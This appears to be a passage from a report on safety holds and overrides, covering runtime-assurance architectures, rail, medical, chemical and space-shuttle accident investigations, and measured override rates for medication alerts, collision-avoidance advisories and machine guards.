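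Researchers disagree about how much engineers must prove about a fallback's safety before the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the fallback and another that assumes nothing about its safety. In one aircraft system, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to avoid the ground. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They replace the advance proof with checks while the system runs, and prove that the system as a whole stays safe even when its controllers issue unsafe commands.

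The original guarantee covers only faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the decision module and the fallback must both run correctly in every control cycle, so a computer that freezes can disable the protection as well as the controller. The module also needs accurate sensor readings. If a temperature sensor at the reactor sticks at 80 °C, the margin and waiting-time conditions will both be met, and the decision module will return control to the advanced controller while the vessel overheats. The trip can still close the feed valve if it has its own sensor.

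## Accident reports on holds that were released wrongly

A formal model can be used to prove that an action needs a certain person's approval, but not to predict how that person will decide when a train is waiting or a launch is due in the morning. Accident investigators have reconstructed such decisions in detail. In each of the seven cases below, someone ended a hold and an accident or near miss followed.

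The four railway cases come from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which does not assign blame. The other three concern a sterilisation plant, a radiotherapy machine and a space shuttle.

### Two level crossings

At Redcar, in north-east England, a signaller opens and closes the sliding gates of a level crossing beside the station. A signal 650 metres up the line protects this crossing and a second one, Church Lane. The interlocking, a set of circuits that blocks conflicting commands, keeps the signal at red unless both crossings are closed to road traffic.

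On 1 May 2024 the signaller opened the gates at Redcar level crossing between two trains to let a queue of cars through, dealt with a telephone request from another signal box, and forgot that the gates were open. When the next train approached, the signal would not change to green. The signal was correctly held at red, but RAIB's *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025) explains that the control panel was blank because the bulb in its red lamp for that signal had failed. The signaller decided that the equipment was faulty, asked the train driver what colour the signal was, learned that it was red, and authorised the driver to pass it. The train hit a car at 23 mph and broke several of the car driver's ribs.

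Because signals sometimes fail, the railway's Rule Book lets a signaller send a train past a red signal. The signaller must first make sure that the gates of any controlled crossing are closed. At Redcar, the signaller had to walk to the window to check, because the crossing can't be seen from the panel. A camera screen showed that the Church Lane crossing was closed, which may have led the signaller to think Redcar was too, since signallers normally close Redcar first. The signaller did not consult the signal box's cards listing the conditions for each train movement, because this movement needed the same checks as almost every other. Three weeks earlier, a manager had sent the signaller a message asking for an explanation of a two-minute delay. The signaller told RAIB that the message had been a reminder not to hold trains up.

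The spoken authority was also incomplete. A driver who passes a red signal must approach every controlled crossing slowly enough to stop, and the signaller must give that instruction. This signaller mentioned only Church Lane. The driver took the omission to mean that there was no problem at Redcar and accelerated to 30 mph before slowing for the station. The driver could not see from a distance that the gates were open, because they slide sideways instead of rising. The crossing also had no equipment to switch on the road's warning lights when a train passed the signal at red.

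RAIB recommended that Network Rail, which owns the track and employs the signallers, study how signallers at Redcar find out whether the crossing is open. Network Rail revised the cards and told signallers to use them every time they authorise a train past a red signal. It was already reviewing which crossings lacked automatic warning lights, partly because of a near miss at Magdalen Road, Cambridgeshire, in 2017, when a signaller had also authorised a train past a red signal with the crossing open. The first review of the route that includes Redcar covered 161 crossings and found 102 that fell short of current standards, including 36 with no automatic warning lights.

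On 21 October 2025, the barriers at Helpston level crossing, near Peterborough, were down for three trains. After two had passed, the signaller forgot the third, a freight train, and pressed the button to raise the barriers. The interlocking had detected the freight train and kept the barriers down. The signaller, who had recently dealt with a real barrier failure, assumed that this was another and overrode the hold within three seconds, according to RAIB's *Near miss at Helpston manually controlled barrier level crossing, 21 October 2025* (2026).

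The signaller looked right, towards the main line, but the freight train was coming along the tracks to the left. The signaller then used the sealed release, a plunger behind a paper seal that overrides the interlocking when pressed together with the raise button. The barriers were still rising as the freight train ran over the crossing, and one waiting car began to move. Nobody was hurt.

The paper seal, which should deter casual use of the plunger and show when someone has used it, had been broken since 4 July. The signaller on duty that day logged the break, but nobody reported it for repair. In about eight months, staff pressed the plunger 183 times, often several times for a single raising of the barriers, and this signaller accounted for almost all of the presses. The habit began because, when engineers closed the line for work, the only other way to raise the barriers was to pump each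 one up by hand, which did not operate the road lights. The signaller's training had included using the plunger in those closures, although the Rule Book allows it only when a faulty track circuit or a broken-down train has locked the barriers down. Managers did not know about the practice. One of them was in the signal box observing the signaller at the time, and may have been a distraction.

RAIB's safety lessons for the whole industry include providing written instructions for foreseeable needs, such as engineering closures, so that staff do not invent their own methods. They also include checking that emergency controls have not come into routine use.

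### "Reset and continue"

After the Train Protection and Warning System stops a train at a red signal, some drivers release the brakes and drive on without the required call to the signaller. The industry calls this "reset and continue".

On 18 August 2006 a freight train backed into platform 4 at Purley, south of London, and stopped so close to its signal that the driver could not see it from his seat. He could see the signal for platform 5, which had turned green for a passenger train. He mistook it for his own, set off, and passed his red signal. The protection system stopped the train 35 metres past that signal. Less than a minute later he drove on, through points set for the passenger train, and continued until the signaller turned another signal red in front of him, 1,650 yards past the first. The passenger train's driver had seen the danger and stopped in the platform.

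The hold was correct, but the driver believed it was false. RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007) traces this belief to two earlier occasions at Purley when the system had stopped him for no reason that investigators could establish. He had also pressed a button that disables the system for 60 seconds, because he expected the system to interfere with the backing movement. The bypass expired about a minute before he passed the signal, and RAIB considers that the bypass probably added to his confusion. Green signals further up the line, also meant for the passenger train, made him more convinced that he had permission to go.

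Freight drivers had found that they could release the brakes in about 30 seconds, instead of waiting the usual minute, by shutting down the cab and restarting it with the key that enables the controls.

Another driver had misread the same pair of signals in November 2002. The system stopped him too, but he did not drive on. After that incident, the freight company told drivers to stop further back, where they could see the signal. A manager left this instruction out when rewriting the company's working document in September 2005, during alterations to the yard, and RAIB could not find out why. After the 2006 incident, RAIB recommended either adding a marker to show drivers where to stop or no longer letting freight trains use platform 4. It also asked for proper training on the protection system and for a change in industry standards to prevent drivers from resetting the system with the key.

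When RAIB reported on Purley, it counted 22 cases of reset and continue across Britain since July 2001. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by an industry working group, gives later figures. By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped 929 trains that had passed a red signal without permission, and 41 of their drivers, or about 4 per cent, had reset it and continued. In the fifty stops before RAIB's report, the rate was 8 per cent.

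RAIB summarises research by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, which suggested several causes. The system also applied the brakes near speed restrictions and at the ends of terminal platforms, often when drivers saw no need for it, and this damaged its reputation. Drivers disliked the paperwork and reported only about a third of all brake applications. The same red light on the cab panel flashed whether the driver had passed a red signal or merely failed to acknowledge a warning, and on many older trains it was outside the driver's normal field of view.

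The industry tried to reduce unnecessary stops. It simplified the reporting rules in 2005, sought permission to remove about 40 per cent of the equipment at speed restrictions, and adjusted the equipment at platform ends so that a train arriving at 10 mph would no longer set it off. RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)*, a project that ran from 2007 to 2009, also developed new versions of the panel that would help a driver work out what had applied the brakes. By 2015 the standard for new trains specified a panel with three indicator lights. A working group judged the change too expensive for its benefit on existing trains, and the Train Protection Strategy Group records that each company decided for itself. Drivers of unmodified trains therefore had to rely on training to interpret the light.

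### One valve, two protections

On 7 March 2015 the steam locomotive *Tangmere* was hauling a charter train towards Wootton Bassett Junction, in Wiltshire. The locomotive's warning system sounds a horn when the train approaches a caution signal or certain speed restrictions, and applies the brakes if the driver does not press a button within 2.7 seconds. Smoke and condensation had obscured the windscreen, so the driver had his head out of the side window. He took 4.1 seconds to respond to a warning, so the system applied the brakes.

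The Rule Book required the driver to let the train stop and then call the signaller. He wanted to keep moving, because a steam train takes a long time to restart and would have delayed others. The fireman, believing he was following the driver's instructions, opened a valve that prevents the warning system from applying the brakes.

Whether this hold was right depends on its purpose. The warning was for an 85 mph speed restriction, and the train was travelling at 59 mph, so the restriction itself posed no danger. But the brakes had come on because the driver had not responded in time. Seconds later, while he was concentrating on getting the brakes released, the train passed a yellow signal, which meant that the next one would be red. A second warning sounded for the yellow signal, and he pressed the button, but he thought the warning was for the speed restriction.

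The valve remained open, which also disabled the Train Protection and Warning System. The system correctly demanded braking when the train approached the red signal too fast, but it could not apply the brakes. The driver braked when he saw the signal, and the train stopped 550 metres beyond it, across a junction that a passenger train had cleared 44 seconds before he passed the signal. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) calculates that a working protection system would have stopped *Tangmere* about 420 metres past the signal, clear of the passenger train's line.

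Opening the valve therefore overrode one hold and bypassed every later one. Neither man fully understood the second effect. The batch reactor would have the same weakness if the switch that released a feed increase also disconnected the high-pressure trip.

Crews on this locomotive had almost certainly come to accept the practice of opening the valve. The warning horn was hard to hear over the cab noise, so drivers often missed it and the brakes came on. Some witnesses recalled crews opening the valve on nearly every journey, others only two or three times in several years. RAIB obtained recorder data for three earlier days on the main line and found that crews had used the valve this way on two of them. The company could not explain why it had kept this data, so the three days may not be typical.

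Two safeguards should have exposed the habit. The valve was supposed to carry a seal. An examiner said he had fitted one before the journey, but most of the crew RAIB interviewed had never seen a seal there. Nobody recorded the seals' numbers, so nobody could match a broken seal to a date. The recorder's channel for the valve had not worked since at least April 2014.

RAIB recommended that the operator, West Coast Railways, review its safety management and safety culture and improve the maintenance of its recorders. In October 2015, seven months after the incident, a fireman working for the same company overrode a brake demand near Doncaster to save time.

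### A supervisor's password

Sterigenics sterilised medical products in Ontario, California, with ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas. The hold was a step in a computer program that washed the gas out of the chamber after each cycle, before anyone could open the door. Skipping the washes required a supervisor's password.

On 19 August 2004, maintenance technicians were testing a chamber with no products in it. They believed it therefore did not need the washes and asked to skip them to save time. Their supervisor agreed, and they moved the program to its last step. The chamber still contained an explosive amount of gas. When the door opened, the ventilation system drew the gas into a device that burns off small residues with a flame. The flame travelled back along the duct and the chamber exploded, injuring four workers.

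The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, published its report in 2006. Unlike the railway cases, this release of a hold had senior approval, but the supervisor shared the technicians' mistaken belief, and no instrument measured the gas in the chamber. The second opinion added little because it was based on the same information, as in the earlier calculation where a reviewer copies the safety agent. The board recommended gas monitoring and asked the company to ensure that anyone with such a password had the training and experience to make safe decisions about the process.

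### One key or a full restart

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents from court papers, correspondence and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine had two kinds of hold. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to restart the machine completely. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", to continue with all the settings kept. The machine allowed this up to five times before it required a full restart. The designers had made the hold harder to release for faults they considered more serious, but they had let some of the most dangerous faults cause only a "treatment pause".

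In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator corrected a typing error quickly, and a software fault left the machine in a dangerous configuration. It delivered perhaps a hundred times the intended dose and then paused. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. Operators did not know what the code meant, and they were used to frequent stoppages that had harmed nobody. The intercom and camera that should have linked the operator to the patient were not working that day. The operator pressed P to resume treatment, and the patient, who was trying to get up from the table, received a second overdose and died five months later.

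Here the hold came too late to prevent the first injury but could have prevented the second. The corrective plan that the manufacturer eventually agreed with regulators made every interruption involving the dose measurement a full suspend and required operators to re-enter all the settings. It also added hardware protection that did not depend on the software. Re-entering the settings would have slowed the operator in Tyler, but it would not have shown the operator what was wrong.

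### The launch of *Challenger*

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal. The worst leakage of hot gas past the rings had occurred on the coldest previous launch, when they were at 53 °F (12 °C). The engineers did not want to launch below that temperature, and the forecast was far colder.

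NASA's booster managers challenged the data, which came from few flights and included leakage on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. The engineers repeated their objections, but the managers alone decided to withdraw the advice against launching. In a signed statement, one of them argued that the temperature data were inconclusive, that the seals could tolerate three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that a second ring would seal the joint if the first did not. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

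The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, concluded in June 1986 that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at the urging of NASA's managers, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Witnesses from Thiokol testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had felt obliged to prove it was unsafe. The officials who finally decided to launch never learned of the engineers' original advice.

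NASA had already imposed a more formal hold in 1985, after earlier damage to the seals. It made the problem a "launch constraint", which was supposed to prevent flights until someone had resolved it, but managers then waived the constraint for each later flight. The commission asked for a policy on who could impose and remove such constraints, recordings of the main pre-launch meetings, and a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA, but NASA did not set up its independent technical authority until later.

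### Comparing the causes

Investigators examined these seven releases because each led to an accident or a near miss. Signallers also send trains past signals that really have failed, after checking that the line is clear, and nobody writes accident reports about those releases. An override can even prevent harm, as when nuclear operators break a limit to keep a reactor cool. The seven cases therefore can't show how often overrides go wrong, or which causes separate bad overrides from good ones. For example, of the 929 drivers whom the system stopped, 888 did not reset it and continue. Investigators interviewed the driver at Purley but not these 888, some of whom may have distrusted the system just as much and called the signaller anyway.

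The reports can provide the reasoning behind each release, although investigators usually had to reconstruct it afterwards. The driver at Purley could not explain why he had driven on. Only the *Challenger* release had a written justification from before the accident.

| Case | What the release took | Belief behind it | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redcar | A spoken authority by radio | The signal was faulty | Walking to the window |
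| Helpston | A plunger and a button | The barriers were faulty | Looking left as well as right |
| Purley | Restarting the cab with a key | The brakes had come on for no reason | Calling the signaller |
| Wootton Bassett | Opening a valve | Stopping would only cause delay | Knowing what else the valve disabled |
| Sterigenics | A supervisor's approval and password | An empty chamber needed no gas washes | Measuring the gas |
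| Therac-25, Tyler | One key | This was another harmless stoppage | Speaking to the patient |
| *Challenger* | A management decision and a signed statement | The case against launching was inconclusive | Waiting for a warmer day |

At Redcar and Purley, the person who released the hold had also created the hazard, by opening the gates at Redcar and by passing the red signal at Purley. The mistake that created the hazard also made the hold look like a fault. A signaller who believes that the gates are closed has no better explanation than a fault for a signal that stays red. At Purley, the signaller could see both trains on his panel, so one call would have been enough to correct the driver.

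Several of the holds came with no usable reason. At Redcar the lamp was dark, and in Tyler the screen showed a code. The light at Purley looked the same for a red signal and a missed warning, though the driver knew which system had stopped him and still thought it was wrong. Better displays would probably have helped most at Redcar, where RAIB thinks a working red lamp might have led the signaller to check the crossing. They would have made little difference to *Challenger*, because the engineers had explained their objection at length.

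At Purley and on the Therac-25, earlier false holds had taught people to distrust the equipment. At Helpston, a single recent barrier failure had the same effect. *Tangmere*'s brakes came on because drivers had missed real warnings, but the warnings were hard to hear, so the stops felt to crews like a defect of the locomotive. Past releases that did no harm can have the same effect as false holds. Each shuttle that returned safely after a waiver made the next waiver easier to justify, although the seals had not improved.

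Most of the releases were quick, which suggests making them harder. Seals were meant to make release harder at Helpston and Wootton Bassett, but in both places the device behind the seal also had routine uses. Signallers used the plunger during engineering closures, and crews opened *Tangmere*'s valve whenever another locomotive had to haul it. When people often break a seal for good reasons, a wrongful break no longer stands out. Giving the routine job its own control would make broken seals rare enough to notice. Difficulty alone is not a reliable safeguard, since the *Challenger* release took a long meeting, senior managers and a written statement.

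The managers at Thiokol and NASA demanded proof of danger, and the engineers had too few cold flights to provide it. At Redcar, Helpston and Purley, nobody argued about proof, but the people who released the holds similarly assumed that each hold was a fault. They did not look for the danger first, although the Rule Book required a check or a call before the train moved or the barriers rose.

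## How often people override protective systems in service

Accident reports cover only the overrides that ended badly. To learn how common overrides are and how many are justified, researchers need records of ordinary work that include every hold. Hospital software can provide these records because it logs each warning and the physician's response. Radar recordings can provide them for aircraft, but researchers studying factory machines have mostly had to rely on asking people.

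### Medication alerts

When a physician orders a drug on a hospital computer, a program checks the order against the patient's record and may interrupt with an alert, for example about a dangerous combination with another drug. The alert is usually a soft stop, which the physician can override without asking a senior colleague, often by picking a reason from a list.

Physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 per cent of the drug-interaction alerts for inpatients in 2020 (6,551 of 7,098), according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports override rates above 90 per cent elsewhere too.

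Override rates should not be read as error rates, partly because physicians can override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason physicians gave, for 33 per cent of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27 per cent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in about three-fifths of overrides, physicians kept the order but said they would deal with the danger. A reason picked from a list does not show whether they did.

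Alerts may also be irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covers emergency patients in South Korea between August 2019 and June 2020. The decision-support software issued 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, about one for every ten orders. Reviewers checked 382 alerts against the patients' records and judged only 28, or 7 per cent, clinically relevant.

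Physicians had overridden 200 of those 382 alerts. Even if all 28 relevant alerts were among the 200, at least 172 of the overrides, or 86 per cent, were of irrelevant alerts. Similarly, at least 154 of the 182 alerts that physicians did not override were irrelevant, so complying with an alert is no better a sign of good judgment than overriding it. The 7 per cent share of relevant alerts does not apply to all 39,286 alerts, however, because the researchers chose twenty drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, expecting these to be the least relevant.

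Some alerts are irrelevant because of their design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds hospital staff to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. It appears whenever a physician opens the task before the pharmacists have finished their part, so a physician who dismisses it has made no mistake. Overriding a relevant alert can also be right if the patient needs the drug and there is no safer one.

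The share of relevant alerts that physicians wrongly override matters most for safety. The override rate does not show this share, just as the release rate of the batch reactor's reviewer did not show how many unsafe changes went ahead. The paper on allergy alerts warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. It also cites research that links such software to up to 81 per cent fewer medication errors among inpatients, so a program may still prevent harm even if physicians override most of its alerts.

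### Why pilots must put the collision warning first

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a first warning about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

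An advisory in effect puts a hold on the flight path that the air traffic controller has cleared, until the system announces that the conflict is over. Crews should respond within five seconds and tell the controller afterwards. In most of the channels described so far, a more senior person may release the hold, but the controller must not release this one. A collision in 2002 showed the danger of letting a controller override an advisory.

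On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic and moving between two screens three metres apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger on his radar could not reach him by phone. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives a timeline.

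Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order. The Boeing crew reported their descent over the radio, but the controller was busy at the other screen. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

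The controller gave one crew an order without accounting for what TCAS had advised the other. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew had acted against their TCAS advisory. The investigators reasoned that an advisory appears only when other protection, including the controller, has already failed. Checking it with the controller would use up the few seconds left.

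Both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection, and the manufacturer's guide to TCAS described the system as a backup to air traffic control. But the Boeing operator's manual clearly required crews to follow an advisory. According to *Überlingen*, an article on MiGFlug's commercial aviation blog, the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, gave advisories precedence over controllers' instructions in November 2003.

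The rule did not end the practice. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of research by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, recounts a near miss over Switzerland in June 2011. The crew of a small business aircraft had an advisory to climb but followed a controller's clearance to descend, against their company's procedures. They passed about a kilometre from an Airbus, with 50 feet of vertical separation. Investigators could not explain why the crew, two experienced management pilots, had followed the controller.

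### How often pilots follow the advisory

Michalski and Drozdowski measured compliance from a year of Eurocontrol's radar recordings, covering more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022). They examined the 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since a crew may have no time to respond to a shorter one.

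Their results depend heavily on how they judged the response. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one at a fixed moment. Method B first allows for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly the aircraft can change its vertical speed. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* gives the totals:

| Time after the advisory | Method | Followed | Flown in the opposite direction |
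|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | A | 38 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 8 seconds | B | 55 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 12 seconds | A | 55 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 12 seconds | B | 54 per cent | 1 per cent |

Method A's eight-second deadline is strict. The standard allows a crew in level flight five seconds to react to a "descend" advisory, and the aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute. A crew that used all five seconds would miss the deadline by 0.1 seconds, and a crew that was climbing would miss it by more. Delays in the radar data partly offset this, because the message can reach the ground up to three seconds late.

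Under both methods, crews had correctly followed only a little over half the advisories by twelve seconds. The methods still give different figures for how many crews flew the wrong way, the most dangerous response. Michalski and Drozdowski think recordings from the aircraft may be needed to settle the difference. They found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, and that airline pilots generally complied better than cargo, military and business-jet pilots.

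Pilots' accounts suggest far fewer failures. Eurocontrol's survey, which collected 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries and covered the five years to 2017, led to an estimate that crews do not follow about 11 per cent of advisories. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. A pilot who levelled off slowly may remember following the advisory, while the radar analysis counts the response as too weak. Pilots may also forget their failures or prefer not to report them.

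Some failures to comply are legitimate. Crews may disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, for example by sending it towards the ground, and some advisories end before anyone can act. The survey's analysts thought that about 38 per cent of the reported cases might be justified for reasons like these.

The most common reason, given in 45 per cent of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. The analysts did not accept this reason. In November 2011 a Finnair crew had another Boeing 757 in sight and continued to descend despite an advisory to climb. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, and the system then had to reverse their advisory to a climb. They had been relying on the Finnair crew to follow the coordinated plan.

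Needless advisories may add to the problem. If one aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned level while another descends quickly to the level 1,000 feet above, TCAS can predict a collision even though both crews intend to level off. The system then advises the crew to level off, as Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) explain in *What's going on up there?*, an article on the first edition of their study. Such "level off" advisories made up 66 per cent of the total, although the article doesn't establish how many were needless. Olszta and Olson, who analysed 36,689 advisories around five American terminal areas, report that some aviation organisations want fewer advisories of this kind.

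Crews can prevent some of these advisories by climbing or descending more slowly as they near their assigned level. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends no more than 1,500 feet a minute within 1,000 feet of it. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps the crew fly the required manoeuvre.

Advisories are also rare. The first edition of the study put the rate at one per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Few pilots see enough of them to form a habit of overriding, as a physician can with daily alerts. Pilots therefore have to learn from training instead of experience, and the survey suggested that they react better in service if their instructors did not warn them during training that an advisory was coming.

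The radar data also showed flights bypassing TCAS. An average of 122 flights a day crossed the area with it out of service, and 14 aircraft flew without it for two weeks. The compliance rate excludes these flights because TCAS issues no advisories when it is switched off.

### A system that takes control

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to prevent this. The system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control and flies the aircraft up and away.

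The design prioritizes avoiding needless activation, so the system waits until the last instant, when an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up already. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog. Otherwise, it returns control once the aircraft is at a safe altitude, according to Asia Times. This release is automatic, like the return of control in a Simplex architecture, and nobody has to establish what went wrong. If the pilot is still unconscious, the system may have to act again.

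Air Combat Command, which operates the Air Force's fighters, reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights ending in 2010. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s and had three confirmed saves, and a fourth followed in May. Lockheed Martin later put the total at ten pilots and nine F-16s saved (some F-16s carry two people). That figure is now several years old and comes from the manufacturer. The system was still in use in March 2026, when AETC's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician repairing its components.

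These counts of saves cannot give an override rate, because they include neither the number of activations in service nor the number that pilots cancelled. Even a save can be hard to establish, because someone has to decide whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. Verger, in *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*, notes that after one activation in July 2020 it was at first unclear whether the software was responsible for the save.

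### Guards on factory machines

Machine guards keep people away from moving parts. Many are interlocked, so that opening one stops the machine. Workers can disable an interlock by fixing a spare magnet or key to its switch, so that the machine runs with the guard open. Safety specialists call this defeating a safeguard, and it is a bypass as defined in this report.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), the first large German study of the practice, combined a questionnaire to about 1,000 safety experts with an examination of about 200 machines. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports the study's best-known result, that people had defeated about 37 per cent of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. They had done so on new machines as well as old ones.

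The German accident insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that respondents estimated, on average, that 27 per cent of machines had a defeated safeguard. They estimated that the bypass was temporary, for a particular task, on 17 per cent of machines and permanent on 10 per cent. A permanent bypass also endangers people who don't know about it.

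The surveys do not establish that the practice has declined, because their figures measure different things. The 2006 figure of 37 per cent is a share of devices on metalworking machines, while the later figure of 27 per cent is a share of machines across many industries. In wood and metal companies, the nearest match to the earlier study, the later estimate was 40 per cent of machines. However, 57 per cent of the respondents thought the practice had declined over the past decade.

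Both figures also rest largely on estimates. The insurers recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media, and people who care about defeated guards may have been more likely to answer. Inspecting a random sample of machines would give a better figure, though workers might restore the guards before the visit.

Asked which tasks most often lead to a bypass, 63 per cent of respondents chose finding and clearing faults, 52 per cent setting up and 51 per cent repairs. For each of these tasks, a worker may need to watch the machine move at close range. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do that, such as a slow mode that works with the guard open, the worker has a reason to defeat the interlock. British research summarised in *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* also identified poor machine design as a major cause. In the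 German survey, 21 per cent of respondents had known a manufacturer's own staff to defeat safeguards while installing or servicing machines.

Half the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew of the bypass. Where superiors tolerated the practice at least sometimes, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had a defeated safeguard, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. For permanent bypasses, the estimates were 11 and 6 per cent. Tolerance may well encourage workers to defeat guards, but the same person supplied both answers, so the difference could also arise because more observant safety officers notice more defeated guards and more tolerant managers.

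About a quarter of the respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts the national total at roughly 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Calculating the risk per bypass from that total would require knowing how many hours people spend working at machines with defeated guards.

### Stops that nobody makes

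Stop-work authority is harder to measure than any of these systems, because a worker who sees a danger and says nothing leaves no record. Researchers can survey workers about such cases, but the results depend on workers' memory and on whether they trust the promise that nobody will punish them for answering honestly.

Aircraft landings are a rare case in which failures to stop are recorded. Airlines require a crew to abandon the landing and go around if the approach is unstable below a set height, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. Flight recorders store the speed and height whether or not the crew goes around. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Most of the others end in a normal landing, which can lead crews to think the limits are stricter than necessary, much as each safe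 shuttle flight made the next waiver easier to grant.

Perez attempted a similar count for artificial intelligence. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 reported incidents of harm using rules he had fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. People mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system in incidents involving physical harm or software agents, and the legal or institutional authority to do so in incidents involving informational, economic or societal harm. People probably stop such systems more often than the 80 per cent figure suggests, because the list would not include a system that somebody halted before it did any harm.

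### Why people obey some systems and override others

| System | Needless holds | Time to decide | What it takes to override | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts | Very common for the drugs reviewed in South Korea | No fixed limit | A click, often with a reason | Overrode 92 per cent in Medina |
| Collision advisories | Can occur when aircraft are correctly separated | About 5 seconds | Nothing, the crew simply carry on | Follow a little over half correctly within 12 seconds |
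| Automatic ground avoidance | Rare by design | Almost none | A deliberate act by the pilot | Saves counted, overrides not |
| Movable machine guards | Whenever a task needs the guard open | No fixed limit | Defeating the switch once | 45 per cent of respondents see frequent or permanent bypassing |
| Light barriers and similar devices | Less of a hindrance | No fixed limit | Defeating the device once | 15 per cent see frequent or permanent bypassing |

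The systems differ in too many ways for the table to isolate one cause. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the same respondents judged both kinds of safeguard in the same workplaces. Three times as many respondents reported frequent or permanent defeating of movable guards as of light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats. DGUV attributes this difference to movable guards hindering work more. That fits the medication alerts, which often hold up work for no good reason and are often overridden.

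Lack of time has no consistent effect on how often people override these systems. A pilot has little time to question an advisory, but also little time to correct a slow response or resolve a conflict with the controller. A physician has time to check an alert properly, but also has other patients waiting.

The effort of obeying a protective system affects how often people override it more than the effort of overriding does by itself. A crew that obeys a collision advisory has to disconnect the autopilot and leave the cleared path, while a crew that ignores it only has to keep flying as before. Obeying automatic ground avoidance takes no effort, because the system works even if the pilot is unconscious. Defeating a machine guard takes some effort, but only once, whereas working with the guard shut slows the operator down on every job.

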